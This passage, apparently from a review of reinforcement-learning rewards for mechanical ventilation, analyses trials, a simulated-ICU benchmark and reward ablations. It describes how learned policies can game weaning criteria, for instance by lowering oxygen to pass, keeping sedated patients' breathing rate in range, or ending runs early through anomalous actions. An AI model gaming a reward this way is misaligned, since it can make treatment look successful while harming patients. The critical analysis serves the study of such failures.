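The study uses a factored conservative Q-learning model, the same type as FactoredCQL, rather than HybridIQL, which the developers had thought clinicians were more likely to accept. The team trained the model on 22 April 2025, before the revised reward appeared. The code is public, but the protocol does not give the reward. It defines ventilator-free days as the days, out of 30, on which a patient is alive and free from invasive ventilation. As written, a patient who comes off the ventilator on day 5 and dies on day 20 is credited with the days in between, whereas the revised reward would give her zero.

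Patients and the public had no part in designing the study, but patients will report their quality of life, anxiety and depression up to 180 days after they enroll. The study will also record reintubations and deaths. Most of the rewards left out these outcomes, and the patients' answers could show whether ventilator-free days are a reasonable proxy for how well patients live afterwards.

*A randomized control trial evaluating the advice* tested bedside advice from a system based on a physiological model of the patient instead of a learned policy. Tundra Space's registry entry, *AI-Guided Mechanical Ventilation in Children*, describes a planned randomized trial in patients aged 1 month to 18 years, which may or may not involve reinforcement learning. The trial will mainly test whether AI advice increases ventilator-free days within 28 days. If the program also learned from ventilator-free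 days, a higher count would not rule out extra deaths, so the trial would have to compare mortality separately to detect them.

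## 2026: removing and enlarging reward terms in a simulated intensive care unit

Most of the rewards described so far came from studies that also differed in patients, actions and learning methods, so the effect of the reward itself is hard to isolate. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo (2026) kept everything else the same and trained seven learning algorithms on five versions of a weaning reward. They then tested each policy on simulated patients.

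### A simulator made of similar patients

The data were 10,633 stays from MIMIC-IV and 3,877 from eICU, all by adults who spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator. The simulator uses 70% of the MIMIC-IV stays. Each simulated patient has three vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate and SpO2), and every hour the program sets FiO2 and the ventilator's breathing rate.

The simulator finds the 100 recorded situations most like the patient's last three hours, keeps those in which doctors chose the settings being tested, and predicts the patient's next state from the changes that followed. If doctors chose those settings in none of the 100, it labels the action anomalous and ends the run. A run also ends when the patient has met the extubation criteria for six hours in a row or has failed to meet them for more than 120 hours, but never because the patient dies.

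Clinicians can look up the cases behind any prediction, which they could not do with a neural network. But the simulator has only 368,169 recorded examples for an estimated 50 trillion possible situations. It can also flag reasonable choices, because if doctors use a setting in 1% of similar patients, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 neighbours received it.

### One hour's reward

| Event | Reward |
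|---|---|
| Each vital sign in its recommended range | +1/3 |
| A vital sign jumps by two or more bands in an hour | −1/3 |
| A ventilator setting changes by more than four bands | −1/2 |
| Every hour | −1 |
| The run ends with the criteria met | +10 |
| The run ends without the criteria met | −10 |
| The program takes an anomalous action | A further −10 |

The criteria are the Pennsylvania thresholds from the 2017 weaning study, including an SpO2 of at least 88% on an FiO2 of at most 50%. The limits on PEEP and arterial pH are missing because the simulator does not model either.

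For a patient whose vital signs are all in range, with no sudden changes, an hour earns

3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0

The program earns −1/3 for an hour in which one vital sign is out of range. Chang and Kuo describe the hourly −1 as an incentive for timely extubation, but in a stable patient the points for vital signs cancel it. If a stable patient is on 60% oxygen, which is too much to meet the criteria for extubation, only discounting makes earlier extubation worth more to the program. With γ = 0.99, for example, an hour's delay lowers the value of the final +10 by about 0.1.

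### Most of the gain comes from imitation

These results are for high-severity patients under the default reward. The eICU rows are for programs that were trained on eICU records and, according to the paper's description of the workflow, tested in the same MIMIC-IV simulator.

| | Physician policy | Imitation | Double DQN | Soft Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIMIC-IV** | | | | |
| Met the criteria | 39% | 92% | 95% | 94% |
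| Took an anomalous action | 2% | 8% | 5% | 6% |
| Hours to meet the criteria | 55.4 | 19.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Total reward | −20.07 | 5.80 | 7.19 | 6.68 |
| **eICU** | | | | |
| Met the criteria | 37% | 92% | 93% | 7% |
| Took an anomalous action | 3% | 8% | 7% | 69% |
| Hours to meet the criteria | 50.3 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| Total reward | −19.38 | 5.72 | 6.77 | −19.78 |

Chang and Kuo conclude that the learned policies outperform physicians, but their physician policy is a program based on how often doctors chose each setting. If it draws new settings at random every hour, it will often fail to meet criteria that must hold for six hours in a row. Suppose 80% of doctors would keep a patient's FiO2 at 50% or below. Six independent draws would all satisfy that limit only 26% of the time, while a policy that always made the most common choice would satisfy it every time.

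The imitation program's results suggest that this matters a great deal. The program learned only to copy doctors, without a reward, yet 92% of its patients met the criteria. The best policies trained on the reward reached 95%, a difference of three patients in 100 that could easily be chance. They were also about three and a half hours faster, which is better evidence that the reward had an effect.

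### Five versions of the reward

One alternative to the default reward drops the penalty for changing settings, another drops all the intermediate rewards for vital signs and settings, a third raises the terminal reward from ±10 to ±100, and the fourth removes the terminal reward.

Two of these changes should make the program hurry. Without intermediate rewards, nothing cancels the hourly −1, so an hour's delay with a stable patient lowers the program's return by about 1.1 points instead of 0.1. With a terminal reward of 100 and γ = 0.99, discounting alone lowers the return by about 1 point for an hour's delay, which is as much as the program earns for keeping all three vital signs in range for an hour.

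The reported times mostly fit this, but the size of the effect is unclear because the paper gives two different baselines. The table shows how many hours high-severity patients took to meet the criteria.

| Change | Algorithm and records | Baseline in the comparison | Default in the main results | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for changing settings | Fitted Q-iteration, MIMIC-IV | 16.46 | 16.46 | 16.29 |
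| No intermediate rewards | Conservative Q-learning, MIMIC-IV | 19.92 | 17.20 | 16.19 |
| No intermediate rewards | Conservative Q-learning, eICU | 23.41 | 18.01 | 18.60 |
| Terminal reward of 100 | DQN, MIMIC-IV | 17.15 | 16.75 | 15.99 |
| Terminal reward of 100 | Conservative Q-learning, eICU | – | 18.01 | 17.39 |

Compared with the main results, dropping the intermediate rewards shortened the time by one hour on MIMIC-IV, rather than nearly four, and lengthened it slightly on eICU. The paper's comparison may have used the version without a terminal reward as its baseline, since the passage contrasts intermediate with terminal rewards. The larger terminal reward shortened the time under either baseline, by about an hour at most.

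Removing the penalty for changing settings saved ten minutes. Removing the terminal reward led two algorithms to use a wider range of settings, but in high-severity eICU cases the number of different combinations rose only from 25 to 28 for one and from 25 to 26 for the other.

The larger terminal reward also led to more anomalous actions, and fewer patients met the criteria. Chang and Kuo see a trade-off between aggressive treatment and safety. But the larger reward should have made the programs more careful, because it widened the gap between meeting the criteria and ending on an anomalous action from 30 points to 210. More likely, the programs had learned little about the penalty for anomalous actions, because they trained on doctors' records, where such actions are rare. Larger rewards can also magnify errors in the Q-values of settings that doctors seldom used.

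Average times can also be misleading because they include only patients who met the criteria. Soft Actor-Critic trained on eICU has the shortest average time in the results, 13.6 hours, because it succeeded with only 7% of patients, presumably the easiest. A reward that causes a policy to fail with difficult patients can therefore appear to speed up weaning.

### Passing by turning down the oxygen

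FiO2 is one of the program's two controls and also part of the criteria. A patient with an SpO2 of 95% on 60% oxygen fails the criteria, but the program can make her pass by lowering the oxygen to 50%, provided her SpO2 stays at 88% or above.

This is partly what a good clinician would do. Lowering the oxygen tests whether the patient still needs it, and the six-hour rule prevents a pass based on one lucky reading. But the test depends on how accurately the simulator predicts her SpO2. Doctors turn oxygen down in patients who are recovering, often because of blood gases or X-rays that the simulator does not include. These patients' SpO2 then stays up, and the simulator may predict the same result for a patient whose lungs have not improved.

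The other control has a similar problem. A deeply sedated patient breathes at whatever rate the ventilator sets, so the program can keep her breathing rate in range, which earns the +1/3 and satisfies that criterion, even if she cannot breathe unaided.

Other designers have tried to keep such measurements out of the reward. DeepVent's team removed FiO2 from its severity score, and Xu and colleagues instruct their language model to exclude direct proxies of treatment "to prevent reward hacking". Excluding them from extubation criteria is harder, because readiness depends partly on how much oxygen a patient needs. One solution would be to judge every policy by the patient's response to the same test, such as an hour on 40% oxygen.

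### When ending the run pays

The program loses points for every hour a patient is unstable, but an anomalous action ends the run and stops the losses. A patient with one vital sign permanently out of range will never meet the criteria. Without discounting, the program loses 40 points for treating her for 120 hours and another 10 for failing, compared with about 20 for an anomalous action in the first hour. Ending the run loses fewer points whenever more than 30 hours remain. With γ = 0.99, ending it at the start is still better, with a loss of about 20 points instead of 26.

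This distorts the total score in the eICU results. The breakdown below assumes no discounting and includes both 10-point penalties for an anomalous action.

| | Physician policy | Soft Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Met the criteria | 37% | 7% |
| Ended on an anomalous action | 3% | 69% |
| Reached the time limit | 60% | 24% |
| Average length of run | 94.3 hours | 54.5 hours |
| Points from how runs ended | −2.9 | −15.5 |
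| Points from the hours before | −16.5 | −4.3 |
| Total | −19.4 | −19.8 |

Patients fared far worse under Soft Actor-Critic, but it lost fewer points before the terminal reward, so the totals are nearly equal. Rescoring the same runs with a terminal reward of 100, an approach similar to the 2024 cross-evaluation, would give totals of about −43 and −97.

Soft Actor-Critic probably did not learn to take anomalous actions in order to end runs. When trained on MIMIC-IV with the same reward, it took such actions in only 6% of runs. Chang and Kuo attribute the anomalous actions to differences between the two databases, which were largest for the two ventilator settings. Still, a program trained by interacting with the simulator might well learn to end runs this way. The designers could prevent this by replacing an anomalous action with the doctors' usual choice and letting the run continue.

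### Meeting the criteria is not extubation

The program never removes the breathing tube. A successful run ends with the patient still on the ventilator, before any breathing trial and without a check of whether the patient can cough or start a breath. Some real patients need the tube put back even though their doctors judged them ready to have it removed. The simulator doesn't include reintubation, so no penalty for it offsets a reward for speed.

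The six-hour rule also comes from a hospital guideline for premature babies, but every patient in this study was at least 20 years old.

### What simulation adds to the records

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists VentAI and the 2021 sedation program among the many studies evaluated only retrospectively. A simulator lets researchers see how a policy's decisions play out, without relying on the few patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. But a simulator built from records inherits their biases, including the link between low oxygen settings and recovery.

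Simulators based on equations for the lungs and circulation avoid that bias, though their equations may be wrong for a given patient. Yu and colleagues used one for their 2026 safety tests. They simulated only 98 patients, and their best policy's small advantage over the clinicians' policy corresponds to 47 patients within the safety limits instead of 43.

A simulator can also expose a bad reward when learning from records isn't the cause of the problem. In *Optimal Control of Mechanical Ventilators with Learned Respiratory Dynamics*, Ward, Asmar and colleagues (2024) tested a controller that simulated 32 random sequences of settings over the next two hours and applied the first step of the best one. It earned slightly more reward than a standard protocol for severe lung failure, but it kept arterial pH in range less often (86% of the time versus 89%), and likewise tidal volume (87% versus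 89%). Ward and colleagues attribute such differences to a mismatch between the reward and the goals of treatment.

Under the paper's printed formula, a healthy heart rate of 91 in a 30-year-old woman scores −39 because it is 10 beats above a very narrow range. An SpO2 of 78%, which is an emergency, scores −2. A dangerously low pH of 7.1 still earns +0.8, compared with +1 for a normal pH. As in the 2017 reward, each measurement's weight depends largely on its units.

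### Changing the reward on the same records

Xu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison without a simulator. They trained one algorithm on data from 2,168 ventilated eICU patients and changed only the reward. They compared the policies using weighted importance sampling with a separate reward written by another language model.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Survival only (±100) | −31.1 |
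| EZ-Vent's hourly target ranges | −25.0 |
| Target ranges and survival | −24.3 |
| Written by a language model (two versions) | −19.0 and −18.4 |
| Clinicians, for comparison | −56.9 |

Adding survival to the target ranges made no clear difference, since the confidence intervals overlap. The low score for survival alone is harder to interpret because the scoring reward also came from a language model and may favor policies trained on similar rewards. A policy that saved more lives but did less to control hourly measurements could score badly. The team had also considered IntelliLung's reward, which is based on ventilator-free days, but found that it gave too little feedback in their patients to train on.

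*VentAgent* uses language models instead of reinforcement learning. Several models propose ventilator settings for simulated patients, and three reviewers argue for oxygenation, acid-base balance and lung protection. The team removed one reviewer at a time and scored the three goals separately.

In severe cases, removing the reviewer for lung protection raised the oxygenation score from 2,181 to 2,296 and cut the lung-protection score from 161 to 68. The acid-base score barely changed. An equally weighted sum of the three scores would have risen by 18 points, so the loss of lung protection would have looked like an improvement.
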